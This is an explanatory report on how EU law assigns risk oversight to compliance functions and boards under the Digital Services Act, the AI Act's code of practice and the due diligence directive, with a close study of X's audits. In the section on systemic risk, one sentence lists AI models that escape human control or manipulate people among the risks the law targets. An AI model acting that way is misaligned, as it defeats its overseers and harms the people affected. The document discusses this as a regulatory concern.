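# Compliance functions and board duties under EU platform, AI and due diligence law

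## What are a compliance function and a management body?

A compliance function is the group of staff who monitor whether their company complies with a law, and who work separately from the people who build and sell its products. A management body is the group at the top of a company that sets strategy, runs the business and oversees those who run it. European Union lawmakers rely on both when they regulate companies whose products could harm large numbers of people, because regulators see little of a company's daily work. They need compliance staff to watch for harm and the management body to listen to them.

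Three EU instruments divide that work differently. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to set up an independent compliance function that reports to the management body. A voluntary code of practice under the AI Act spreads responsibility among directors, executives and auditors at the developers of the most advanced AI models. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (the due diligence directive) puts its duties on the company itself and contains little about officers or boards.

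Job titles vary across all three settings and include head of compliance, chief risk officer and vice president for safety. "Risk officer" is a convenient general term for any senior person whose job is to monitor risk.

### One board or two

Board structure varies with national company law. Companies in the United States, Britain and Ireland usually have a single board, where executives and outside directors sit together. A German stock corporation has two boards, and nobody may sit on both. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers, and can dismiss them for good cause.

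EU rules accommodate this difference by describing functions instead of boards. The glossary in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the AI code that concerns the most capable models, defines a management body as "a corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law" with power to perform two functions. In its executive function, the body sets the organisation's direction and manages it from day to day. In its supervisory function, it oversees and monitors the executives' decisions. National law determines whether different people within one body or separate parts of the body perform these functions.

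Bank regulators have used the same split for longer. The European Banking Authority (EBA) is the EU agency that writes common guidelines for banks and their supervisors. Its *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) goes into more detail than the code's glossary. In the draft, the supervisory function reviews the executives' performance, challenges their strategy, and scrutinises whether risk management and internal controls are sound. The draft also counts people the board appoints to direct the business as part of the executive function, so "management body" can include senior executives who are not directors.

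The reporting line matters most when an officer disagrees with the chief executive. Suppose a risk officer at an AI company concludes that a new model is not safe to release, but the chief executive wants to release it. If the officer reports to the executive function, the objection goes to the chief executive, who may also set the officer's budget and pay. An officer who reports to the supervisory function can instead take the objection to people whose job is to question and, as a last resort, replace the chief executive.

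Under the EBA draft, banks' control functions should have direct access to the supervisory function and report to it. The DSA is less specific. Article 41, its rule on compliance, requires the head of compliance to report to "the management body" but does not specify which of the two functions that means (the article is reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*).

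In a two-board company, the officer at least knows which board to take an objection to. This is harder in a one-board company, because the chief executive normally sits on the board that would hear the objection and may also chair it. Under EU banking law, the chair of the supervisory function may not also be chief executive, but may hold other executive roles, as the European Banking Federation (EBF) observed in its comments on the EBA's draft. Article 41 contains no such ban for platforms.

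Some in the industry think regulators rely too heavily on the distinction. The *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* (the EU's Capital Requirements Directive for banks), one of the comments the EBA received, points out that directors on a one-tier board exercise both functions collectively. It argues that rules dividing their responsibilities can conflict with national company law. The objection has some merit, because in a one-board company "the supervisory function" describes part of what the directors do and is not the name of a separate organ. An officer who wants to reach it needs a specific body to approach, usually a committee of non-executive directors such as the risk or audit committee.

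Reaching the non-executive directors may not be enough either. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) argues that they need an independent ally inside the company because they work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. The EBA describes similar problems at the banks that failed in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Control staff had limited access to the supervisory function, and its members might not have understood the complexity of the business or its risks.

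### The three lines model

The three lines model, still often called the three lines of defence, is the usual way to decide who should oversee whom. It separates those who own a risk from those who monitor it, and both from those who independently check the whole arrangement. Its origins are unclear, but it probably took shape in the late 1990s or early 2000s. It spread widely after the financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it.

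For example, an AI company's researchers might be training a model that could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. The head of research owns that risk, so the research team has to test for the ability, build safeguards and keep the danger within whatever limit the company has set. A risk officer monitors the risk. The officer may help write the testing policy, but also asks whether the tests were hard enough and whether the limit makes sense, and warns the chief executive and the board's risk committee if not. An internal auditor then checks the work of both, including whether the tests happened as the policy demands and whether the risk officer saw the raw results or only a summary prepared by the research team. The auditor takes the findings to the board's audit committee without going through the head of research or the risk officer. This independent check that risk management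 is adequate is called assurance, and outside auditors can provide it too.

In a bank, the monitoring line has two parts. The EBA has the risk management function form an overall view of the bank's risks, while the compliance function monitors whether the bank obeys the law and its own policies, and advises the management body on both. The DSA's compliance function covers both kinds of work, since its officers must attend to risks to society as well as legal compliance.

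On Schuett's reading of the model, a risk officer in the monitoring line advises and challenges, but someone else decides. He places a company's legal and compliance team in that line only if it has no decision power and merely supports the product side. If the team is itself responsible for making the company comply, it belongs with the owners of the risk. In his scheme, the internal auditors are the board's "eyes and ears", complemented by the chief risk officer's reporting line to the risk committee. The EBA gives the monitoring line more power, allowing risk and compliance staff to step in to have the business units' controls changed where necessary.

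Critics have found plenty wrong with the model in practice. Schuett reports four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified in 2015:

- People who take risks earn more from profit than from caution.
- Monitors sit too close to the profit-seekers and pick up their attitudes.
- Monitors often lack the expertise to challenge the people they watch.
- Internal audit is only as good as the individual auditors.

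Other critics add that when there are several layers of control, everyone can assume that someone else is handling the problem, and that monitors may not realise they see only what the product side chooses to show them. The second concern is especially serious in AI, where a handful of researchers may be the only people who understand a test result.

The model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. A 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland found that 88% of organisations had adopted it, including 96% of financial institutions. But Schuett found no high-quality study that tested whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 chief audit executives at German multinationals,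 managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that auditors had not visited. That survey was small and measured only perceptions. The case for the model rests mostly on its logic, as Schuett acknowledges about his own argument.

When he wrote in 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the AI research labs seemed to have adopted it. Three years later, the AI code included its main features in its expectations for developers.

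### The three instruments

The DSA is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national legislation. Its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the Union's population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), and the European Commission has to designate each service. The act entered into force on 16 November 2022, the Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023, and the rules began to apply to online intermediaries generally on 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Designated services had to comply sooner, four months after the Commission notified them. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, the first round covered seventeen platforms and two search engines, including Facebook, TikTok and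 Google Search. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because its Channels feature had passed the threshold, with 51.7 million average monthly users.

The AI Act is also a regulation, but the code of practice under it is voluntary. Article 55 of the Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to test their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. It does not mention officers or boards, a gap the code fills. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A provider that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not must show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

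The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers responsibility for risk, and Meta is not listed. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code also apply to developers that don't sign. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

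Like any directive, the due diligence directive binds the member states, which must write it into national law, and those national laws bind companies. It covers harm to people and the environment in a company's own operations and along its chain of business partners. It applies to companies above a certain size, whatever they make. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* puts the main threshold for EU companies, after the cuts of February 2026, at 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives 26 July 2029 as the date from which companies must comply.

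### Two meanings of systemic risk

Both digital laws tell companies to manage "systemic risk", and they mean different things by it. Under the DSA the term covers a list of harms to society that may arise from how a very large service is designed, how it functions and how people use it. The list has four parts:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
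- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

Article 34, as reproduced by Prighter, requires providers to assess these risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

Under the EU AI Act, the danger comes from what a model can do. The definition printed with *Article 51* requires a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products others build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of models that help someone cause a chemical, biological or nuclear disaster, that escape human control, or that people use for cyberattacks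 or to manipulate others, and it also includes threats to fundamental rights.

The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter assumed it would concern only 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. The Commission is now reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

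A video feed that steers teenagers towards material on self-harm can be a systemic risk under the DSA even if its software is quite simple. The AI Act can apply the same term to a model that few people use, if the model can plan a serious cyberattack. The two meanings overlap on fundamental rights, and some companies have to deal with both. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run services designated under the DSA and have signed the AI Act's code of practice, so a risk officer at one of them who warns the board of a "systemic risk" needs to say under which law.

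### Eight levers of authority

Authority here means the ability to change a decision. A risk officer can have an impressive title and direct access to the board and still lack it. Eight levers help to provide this authority, and they depend on one another. For example, the power to stop a launch is of little use to an officer who learns of the launch only when it is publicly announced, or whom the chief executive can dismiss for using that power.

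- Separation from product work comes first, because an officer who also runs research or sales ends up judging their own results.
- The reporting line determines who hears a warning, and whether that person has any reason to bury it.
- Access to information frees the officer from relying on what the product teams choose to pass on. In an AI company it has to include raw test results.
- Control over appointment and removal may lie with the chief executive alone or with the wider management body. Under Article 41 a platform cannot remove its head of compliance without the management body's prior approval.
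- Resources mean staff and money, and at an AI developer also computing power, since safety tests compete with product teams for the same chips. The European Commission's chapter lists computational resources by name.
- The power to delay or stop a decision is the closest of the eight to authority itself. The EBA wants risk and compliance staff involved in approving new products and significant changes. Article 41 gives platform compliance officers no express veto.
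- Protection from retaliation covers demotion, bad reviews and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal. An officer who expects any of these will tend to soften the warning.
- A channel to the regulator gives the officer somewhere to go when the management body will not listen. It may be part of the job, as it is for DSA compliance officers, who must cooperate with the authorities. It may also be an emergency exit, like the confidential whistleblower tool that the European Commission's AI Office runs for people who work with AI providers.

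## What does the Digital Services Act require?

The seven paragraphs of Article 41 of the DSA cover the compliance function's separation from product work, its resources, its reporting line to the management body, the removal of its head and its contact with regulators. They include no express right to information, no power to stop a launch and no protection from retaliation short of dismissal.

### Independence and standing

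A very large platform or search engine must set up a compliance function that is independent from its "operational functions". None of the act's definitions, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), explains that phrase. Engineering, product design and advertising sales are clearly operational. A trust and safety team is harder to classify, but its staff write content rules and take down posts, so they run part of the service. A head of compliance who also managed that team would be checking work he or she had ordered.

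The compliance function needs only "one or more" officers, so one person could be enough. It must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources" to monitor the company's compliance, which is a lower standard than having enough to change what the company does. The act sets no staffing ratio or minimum budget. The monitoring standard is the closest Article 41 comes to a right to information. It helps an officer when a product team withholds documents, because monitoring a launch requires seeing them.

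The head of the compliance function must be an independent senior manager with "distinct responsibility" for it. The same phrase appears in *Article 76 Treatment of risks*, the part of the Capital Requirements Directive that governs risk management in banks. That article lets a small or simple bank give the job to another senior person who has no conflict of interest, but Article 41 of the Digital Services Act has no such exception. The management body must also make sure that compliance officers have the right qualifications, knowledge and experience, though Article 41 sets no such standard for the directors who will hear their warnings.

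### Warning and removal

The head of compliance reports directly to the management body and "may raise concerns and warn that body". The word "may" makes raising concerns and giving warnings a right rather than a duty.

The wording of that right is odd. It applies where Article 34 risks, or breaches of the act, "affect or may affect the provider". Read literally, this lets the officer warn the directors only about dangers to the company, but Article 34 is about harm to society. A video feed that ruins teenagers' sleep, for example, may never harm the company. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant to exclude a warning about that, and an officer could usually justify one anyway by pointing out that failing to deal with such a risk breaches the act. The phrase makes more sense in bank law, where a nearly identical sentence lets risk managers warn of developments that affect the bank.

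Under Article 41, a company cannot remove the head of compliance without the management body's prior approval. This protection does not extend to more junior officers who raise concerns, and it covers only removal. A chief executive who wanted the head of compliance to raise fewer concerns could freeze that person's pay or move half the team to another department without the management body's approval, as long as the remaining resources were still "sufficient".

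### Six tasks and one difficult verb

The final text of the act from the Council of the European Union gives compliance officers six tasks:

- (a) cooperate with the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the company has its main EU base;
- (b) ensure that the company identifies and properly reports all Article 34 risks, and takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them;
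- (c) organise and supervise the company's part in the yearly independent audit;
- (d) inform and advise managers and employees about their obligations;
- (e) monitor the company's compliance with the act;
- (f) monitor its compliance with any codes of conduct or crisis protocols it has joined.

The company must give the head's name and contact details to both regulators, so the Commission knows whom to call.

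Task (c) is awkward for officers because the audit they organise covers the whole chapter of the act that contains Article 41, and so examines the compliance function itself. Under the three lines model, an internal auditor who reports separately to the board would check the compliance staff's work, but Article 41 does not require a platform to have such an auditor.

Task (b), ensuring that the company takes effective measures, is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the article. An officer can cooperate, advise and monitor without anyone else's consent, but engineers have to build the measures and executives have to fund them. Article 41 gives the officer no power to instruct either group or to hold back a product until they have finished.

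The more natural reading of the compliance officers' duty to ensure effective mitigation is a narrow one. Officers make sure that the company has a working process, tell the directors when it fails, and leave the decision with them. The text supports this reading because the officers' right to warn is "without prejudice to" the management body's own responsibilities, and it is the management body that must take part in decisions on risk. Officers have good reason to argue for a broader reading, in which "sufficient authority" means enough authority to bring about effective mitigation. A company whose product managers routinely overrule compliance would then be in breach.

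The mismatch arose from how the DSA adapted bank law. In bank law, Article 76 requires a bank's risk management function to ensure that all material risks are identified, measured and properly reported, but not that they are mitigated. The same paragraph requires the function to be actively involved "in all material risk management decisions". The DSA extended the duty to cover mitigation but left out the requirement to involve the function in decisions. Article 41 of the DSA applies the words "actively involved" to the management body instead.

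### What the management body owes

Paragraphs 5 to 7 impose duties on the management body. It must define, oversee and be accountable for implementing the arrangements that keep the compliance function independent, including the division of responsibilities and the prevention of conflicts of interest. At least once a year, it must review and approve the company's strategies and policies on Article 34 risks. It must also spend enough time on risk management, take an active part in the decisions and ensure that risk management has adequate resources.

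A capable head of compliance could use these paragraphs to gain influence over risk decisions. Directors must take an active part in those decisions, so they cannot easily refuse to put them on the agenda. The head could also draft a policy under which no significant feature launches without the compliance function's agreement, and ask the management body to adopt it at the yearly approval. Article 41 does not require such a veto, but it does not prevent a company from granting one.

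On timing, the DSA is stricter than bank law. Directive 2024/1619, which amended the Capital Requirements Directive, has a bank's management body review its risk policies at least every two years, according to the text from the Council of the European Union. In most other respects banks face more detailed rules:

- A significant bank must have a risk committee made up entirely of non-executives.
- The supervisory function, and the risk committee where there is one, decide what risk information they receive, in what format and how often.
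- Directors must have enough knowledge and experience for their duties.
- The 2024 amendments also make each bank write down the individual duties of its executives and senior managers, and show the document to its supervisor on request.

Article 41 has no equivalent of any of these. It makes the management body accountable as a group, so it is unclear which director should answer for a severely understaffed compliance team.

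### Assessing a feature before launch

An officer's best chance to affect a product is the risk assessment that Article 34 requires before a provider launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact".

Suppose a video platform plans to reward users for watching every day. The product team knows about the plan months before anyone else. Someone has to decide whether the feature is likely to have a critical impact, but the act does not define "critical impact" or assign the decision to the compliance function. If the product team classes the feature as a minor change, no assessment takes place, and the compliance officer may first learn of the feature from press reports.

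If the company does recognise the risk, it has to assess how daily rewards might affect, for instance, children's sleep, and put suitable safeguards in place. The duty rests on the company, so the product team can write the first draft of the assessment. *DSA Recital 99* describes the role of compliance staff most clearly. Companies should involve them "properly and in a timely manner" in all issues under the act, including the risk assessment and the choice of safeguards. The phrase comes almost word for word from the General Data Protection Regulation, where it is a binding rule about data protection officers. In the DSA it appears only in a recital, an introductory statement that helps courts interpret a law but creates no obligations.

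The assessment must come before the launch, but the officer does not have to approve it. If a team is about to launch a high-risk feature without an assessment, the officer can tell the management body that the launch would break the law. A thin assessment is harder to challenge, because the dispute is over whether the evidence was good enough, and the product team usually holds most of the evidence. The officer can still insist on a written record of the objection, take it to the management body, and answer truthfully if the Commission asks. A company that wants its officer to have more influence has to provide for that in its own procedures, starting with a rule that compliance staff, not the product team, decide which features need an assessment.

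### From compliance officers to a compliance function

The European Commission's first draft, *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act) and amending Directive 2000/31/EC* (2020), was much weaker. It provided for "compliance officers" with four tasks, none of which mentioned risks to society. They could be outside contractors and reported to "the highest management level". The platform had to give them resources and let them work independently, but the draft did not restrict their dismissal. The role closely resembled that of the data protection officer, who can also be a contractor and reports to the highest level of management.

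National governments rewrote the article in their November 2021 position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). They replaced the officers with a compliance function and took much of the new wording from bank law. They also added nearly all the management body's duties and the task of ensuring that the company identifies and mitigates risks.

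| | Commission draft, 2020 | Council position, 2021 | Article 41 as adopted | Bank law before the 2024 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head | The platform appoints its officers | The management body | No rule | No rule |
| Whom the head reports to | The highest management level | The management body, "independent from senior management" | The management body | Where necessary, the management body in its supervisory function, independent from senior management |
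| Who must approve removal | No rule | The management body | The management body | The management body in its supervisory function |
| Review of risk policies | No rule | At least yearly | At least yearly | Periodically |

The final negotiations weakened the head of compliance's position in two ways. Under the Council's version, the management body would have appointed the head. Under the adopted text, it only has to ensure that the head is an independent senior manager, so the chief executive can pick the candidate. The negotiators also removed the words "independent from senior management" from the sentence on reporting. The wording of Recital 99 is even looser, with the head reporting to "the management" of the company.

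The most important difference from bank law, already present in 2021, is who must approve the removal of a senior control officer. A bank needs approval from the management body "in its supervisory function" before it removes its head of risk, so the people who oversee the executives have to agree. For the head of compliance, Article 41 requires approval only from "the management body", which the act does not define. In a company with two boards, the management board could claim to be that body and approve the dismissal of someone who had been criticising its own decisions. In a company with one board, the chief executive could vote on the dismissal, and if every director is an executive, the approval requirement adds very little protection.

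The wording arguably supports a stricter reading. The sentence on warnings refers to the management body's "supervisory and managerial functions", so the drafters knew that the body had two roles. By writing "management body" without qualification elsewhere, they may have meant the whole body, including non-executives. A chief executive would then need at least some non-executives to agree. This would provide real protection on a board with a majority of independent members, but it could not help at a company with no independent members.

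The DSA contains a reduced version of a bank rule that lawmakers later decided was too weak for banks. The old bank rule protected only the head of risk management. The 2024 amendments extend the protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, and require all three functions to be independent of the executives on the management body. They also drop the words "where necessary" from the right to report to the supervisory function. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the changes into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024).

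The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has a parallel provision for "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach their customers. Prighter's *Article 28 Compliance function* sets out the same requirements for independence, stature, a direct reporting line and yearly approval of policies. It also contains the same rule on removal, again without the words "in its supervisory function". The officers' work differs because the DMA is about fair competition. They organise the company's compliance measures as well as monitoring them, and they have no task concerning harm to society. Their right to warn applies wherever a risk of non-compliance arises, whether or not the risk affects the company.

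### Whose management body?

All these duties belong to the management body "of the provider", but it is not obvious which company is the provider. Many large American and Chinese platforms serve Europeans through an Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary's directors form its management body, but staff at the parent company abroad may design the recommendation algorithm and set the launch date. If the provider is the Irish company alone, its head of compliance can report to the Irish board and have the risk policies approved there every year. The company would then comply with Article 41 even if no warnings reached the people with power over the product.

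The Commission took a much wider view of the provider when it fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. According to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026), this was the first fine on a very large platform under the DSA, and the decision became public only because a US House committee released it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) defines the provider as any "economic unit" that provides the service, and such a unit may include several companies and even a controlling shareholder. In this case the unit consisted of the Irish company X Internet Unlimited Company, two American parent companies (X Holdings and X.AI Holdings) and Elon Musk.

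This reasoning matters to a head of compliance because a subsidiary may be unable to decide for itself how the service works and may simply carry out its parent's instructions. Complying with the act then requires decisions by the parent, so in the Commission's view the parent must be bound as well. To identify who was in control, the Commission used a test from competition law, which presumes that a company that owns all of another exercises decisive influence over it unless it can prove otherwise. The evidence for Musk's control included his posts on X, where in November 2022 he announced the new checkmark policy and in February 2023 he wrote about ending free access to the platform's data.

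X objected that the Commission had addressed its designation only to the Irish company. The Commission answered that it designates services under the DSA, not the companies behind them. Under the DMA, the Commission designates the company itself as a gatekeeper, which makes it easier to argue that Article 28 means the board at the top of the group. X also told the Commission in May 2025 that the Irish company would have "exclusive decision-making authority" over the service in the EU, but this did not change the outcome. The Commission did drop its earlier, broader position that Musk's other companies, such as SpaceX and Neuralink, were also part of the provider.

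Fabbri concludes that enforcing the DSA has become a matter of corporate governance as well as platform governance. The effect on Article 41 is less certain. The Commission had asked X about the article in October 2023, but left it out of the formal proceedings it opened that December. The decision therefore settled who was liable for breaches of three other articles, and the Commission did not have to identify the board to which X's head of compliance should report. The decision's logic favours the parent's board, since a warning is of little use to directors who cannot act on it. But an economic unit has no board of its own, as national law gives each company a separate one, and the unit behind X contained three companies and a private individual. The cautious course is for the head of compliance to report to both the Irish board and the parent's.

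The head of compliance cannot be removed without the management body's approval, but this safeguard may achieve little when one person controls the group. The Commission's decision quotes a US court order that describes Musk as chairman, sole director and controlling shareholder of the company he merged Twitter into in 2022. When a board has only one member, that member alone decides whether to approve the removal, and a head of compliance could be asking for protection from the person whose decision they had challenged.

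The EU's General Court may reject the Commission's wide definition of "provider". In February 2026, X.AI Holdings asked the court to annul the decision (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). The company argues that the DSA's text and history do not support the Commission's definition, and that the competition-law doctrine behind it does not apply to the DSA. If the court agrees, platforms will have a stronger case for letting the reporting line under Article 41 end in Ireland.

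## Has the compliance function had authority inside platforms?

Most of the public evidence comes from the independent audit that every very large platform and search engine must commission each year. The auditor rates the company's compliance with each of its DSA obligations, including the seven paragraphs of Article 41, as positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and it may remove confidential passages from the report before publishing it.

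X is the most useful case because two firms have examined its compliance function in successive years, and the first recorded signs of trouble.

### X's first audit

FTI Consulting audited X for the year to August 2024. In the summary of X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, FTI wrote that the compliance function had "experienced challenges in asserting its authority within the organization" and needed more influence over decisions. In the detailed pages, FTI explained that the business side had responded to compliance staff's requests with "numerous delays". FTI thought the company might simply be adapting to a new law. X had appointed its current compliance officer only in March 2024, about seven months into the audited year, and FTI could see little of how the function had worked before then.

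Slow answers affect the compliance function's authority, because an officer who waits weeks for documents may receive them after the launch they concern. FTI wrote that it "has not been clear" whether the function had enough authority and stature, which Article 41.1 requires. It still rated X's compliance with that provision positive and made no recommendation. Under Article 41.5, it even called the function "suitably empowered".

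These statements are hard to reconcile. FTI gave weight to X's written policies and to how readily the compliance staff supplied information. The staff's cooperation with FTI is weak evidence of whether product managers listened to them.

FTI's testing method is part of the explanation. For the six tasks in 41.3, FTI checked that X had assigned each one to the compliance officer. One of those tasks is to ensure that the company takes effective measures against Article 34 risks. X passed the test for that task even though FTI found its measures ineffective elsewhere in the same report. The test for 41.6 was even less suited to the requirement, which is that the management body review and approve risk policies every year. FTI's evidence was that X had sent documents to the Commission, after the requested date.

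FTI was more demanding about 41.7, which requires the management body to take an active part in risk decisions and provide adequate resources. X supplied partly redacted records of the approval process, so FTI could not see what management had done, and X supplied nothing on resources. FTI accepted that the management body knew about risk management at X but could not establish that it was actively involved in decisions. It still chose "positive with comments" over "negative", partly because it had seen no evidence that management was uninvolved. On that reasoning, a company can get a better result by redacting its records than by handing over minutes that show an inattentive board.

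Under Article 41, FTI recommended only that X keep full minutes when it reviewed its risk assessments. X promised in its *Audit Implementation Report* that its board minutes would record those discussions from the next relevant meeting. Better minutes would help the next auditor but would not make the business side answer compliance requests any faster.

### A second auditor, a clean result

X then hired the accountancy firm BDO, which examined the period from August 2024 to June 2025. In X's second audit report, BDO rated all seven paragraphs of Article 41 positive.

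| Requirement | FTI's rating, 2024 | BDO's evidence for a positive rating, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient authority, stature and resources (41.1) | Positive | Interviews, including with compliance staff; documents on the function's duties and reporting line |
| Qualified and independent head (41.2) | Positive with comments | Interviews; an assessment of the head's suitability; documents on independence |
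| Six tasks (41.3) | Positive | Interviews; documents assigning the tasks |
| Yearly approval of risk policies (41.6) | Positive | Interviews; a document showing the board's review and approval |
| Active management body, adequate resources (41.7) | Positive with comments | Interviews; a document showing the board's involvement; what appears to be a list of staff and their titles |

Some of this probably reflects real improvement, since the compliance function was a year older. The second audit also rests on better evidence about the board's involvement, because BDO saw documents about the board's work that FTI had either not received or received in redacted form.

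BDO's report is less convincing on authority. BDO asked compliance staff and others whether the function had enough authority, read the documents that set the function up, and concluded that it did. The published report does not mention the delays that FTI had described, so a reader cannot tell whether they stopped. A list of job titles also does not show that resources are adequate, because that depends on how much work those people have to do.

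The two audits also describe different reporting lines at X. In FTI's audit, the compliance officer reports to the chief executive, while in BDO's, the head of compliance reports to the board of directors. X may have changed the reporting line between the audits, or the firms may have described the same arrangement differently. If X changed it, this is the clearest gain in authority in either audit, because the head of compliance can now take an objection past the chief executive to the board.

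However, the board BDO describes belongs to X's Irish subsidiary, and BDO did not report testing whether a warning would reach the American parent companies or Elon Musk.

BDO's rating for the six tasks is especially hard to interpret because BDO declined to judge ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It therefore gave a positive rating to the people who must ensure effective mitigation without judging whether X's mitigation was effective. Those ten omissions were also the reason BDO gave X a negative opinion overall.

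Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, argues that X replaced FTI, a critical auditor, with BDO, which it could expect to hold back. FTI had been the only first-year auditor to issue negative ratings on systemic risk, and X had refused to carry out the recommendations that followed. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give conclusions on obligations under investigation. Of the nineteen services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

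Albert's inference is plausible, though he acknowledges that the DSA permits a change of auditor and that some other EU audit regimes require one. Article 41 is unlikely to have been the motive, since FTI's ratings under it were already favourable. The change left outsiders with less detail about the compliance function. The trouble at X was apparent from FTI's written comments but not from its ratings, and BDO's report has no comparable comments on that function.

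### What interviews and documents can establish

BDO relied on inquiry and inspection, which in auditing mean asking people questions and examining records. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes three other techniques in the same tradition: watching staff carry out a procedure, confirming facts with third parties, and repeating the procedure independently. The paper studies the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, looking at recommender systems, advertising and the profiling of minors. It argues that these techniques suit ledgers and approval workflows, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow, but are much less suited to constantly changing algorithms.

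Their study did not cover Article 41, but the compliance function poses a similar difficulty. Documents can prove that the head of compliance has a right to address the board, that the board approved a policy, and that it discussed risk at a particular meeting. They are weaker evidence of what happens when the head asks a product manager to postpone a launch. Interviews might provide that evidence if staff speak freely, but employees have reasons to be careful. BDO published its conclusions without reporting what anyone had told it.

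For a better test, the auditor could sample the year's launches and find out when compliance staff first heard about each one, which documents they requested, how long they waited, whether they objected and what changed as a result. FTI's remark about delays is the closest either audit of X comes to this. A year without objections would also deserve questions, since it could mean that the products were safe or that nobody in compliance dared to object.

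Auditors can reply that they were not asked to do this. They test against the statute and against benchmarks that the provider sets, and the DSA does not define how much authority is "sufficient". In BDO's audit of X, the company was responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where needed. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that the Big Four accountancy firm EY agreed with Meta to give no opinions on legal interpretation. The Commission's audit rules partly support the auditors, because they require auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the provider's benchmarks. An auditor who devised a stricter standard would also risk the Commission contradicting it later.

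Holznagel argues that the rule about benchmarks can cover only measurements, and that auditors should interpret the law themselves. Otherwise a platform would pass its audit by complying with its own reading of the DSA. He concedes that bolder auditors would reach more subjective and varied conclusions, but considers the variety useful while the law is unsettled.

His argument on Article 41 is stronger. BDO's stated criterion for 41.1 is the text of the article, with no published benchmark for authority from X or anyone else. BDO must have used some standard to decide that X's compliance function had enough authority, but readers cannot see what it was.

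Auditors can challenge a client's reasoning when they choose to. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe services and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

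### Results at other platforms

Auditors have also rated other platforms' compliance functions well. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 audits published in 2025. Between 88% and 96% of ratings were positive, depending on the paragraph of Article 41, compared with 79% across all audited obligations. The 88% was for Article 41(7), on the management body's involvement and resources. All the negative ratings for Article 41 concerned one platform, which KPMG does not name.

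The previous year's results were somewhat worse. The rules on the head of compliance in 41.2 drew the most remarks of any paragraph in the article, with 5% of ratings negative and 16% positive with comments. Some platforms had no formally established management body for the head to report to. By contrast, Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* lists the yearly approval of risk policies among the obligations with the most positive results across the first nineteen services. FTI rated X positive on that same requirement based on documents sent to the Commission, so a high score may sometimes reflect an easy test.

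KPMG and Deloitte have a commercial interest in these figures because both audit platforms under the DSA and benefit if the audits look rigorous and the platforms appear to be improving. KPMG has audited TikTok, and Deloitte has audited LinkedIn. Deloitte also offers its analysis to platforms' compliance teams, who are potential clients. Solarova and colleagues discuss the wider danger of "audit capture", in which auditors' dependence on the companies they examine biases the results.

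KPMG also found that auditors often had to examine individual records because the governance controls they would normally test did not exist. Some platforms lacked approvals from the head of compliance, structured training on the DSA, or adequate evidence of the compliance function's role, authority and reporting lines.

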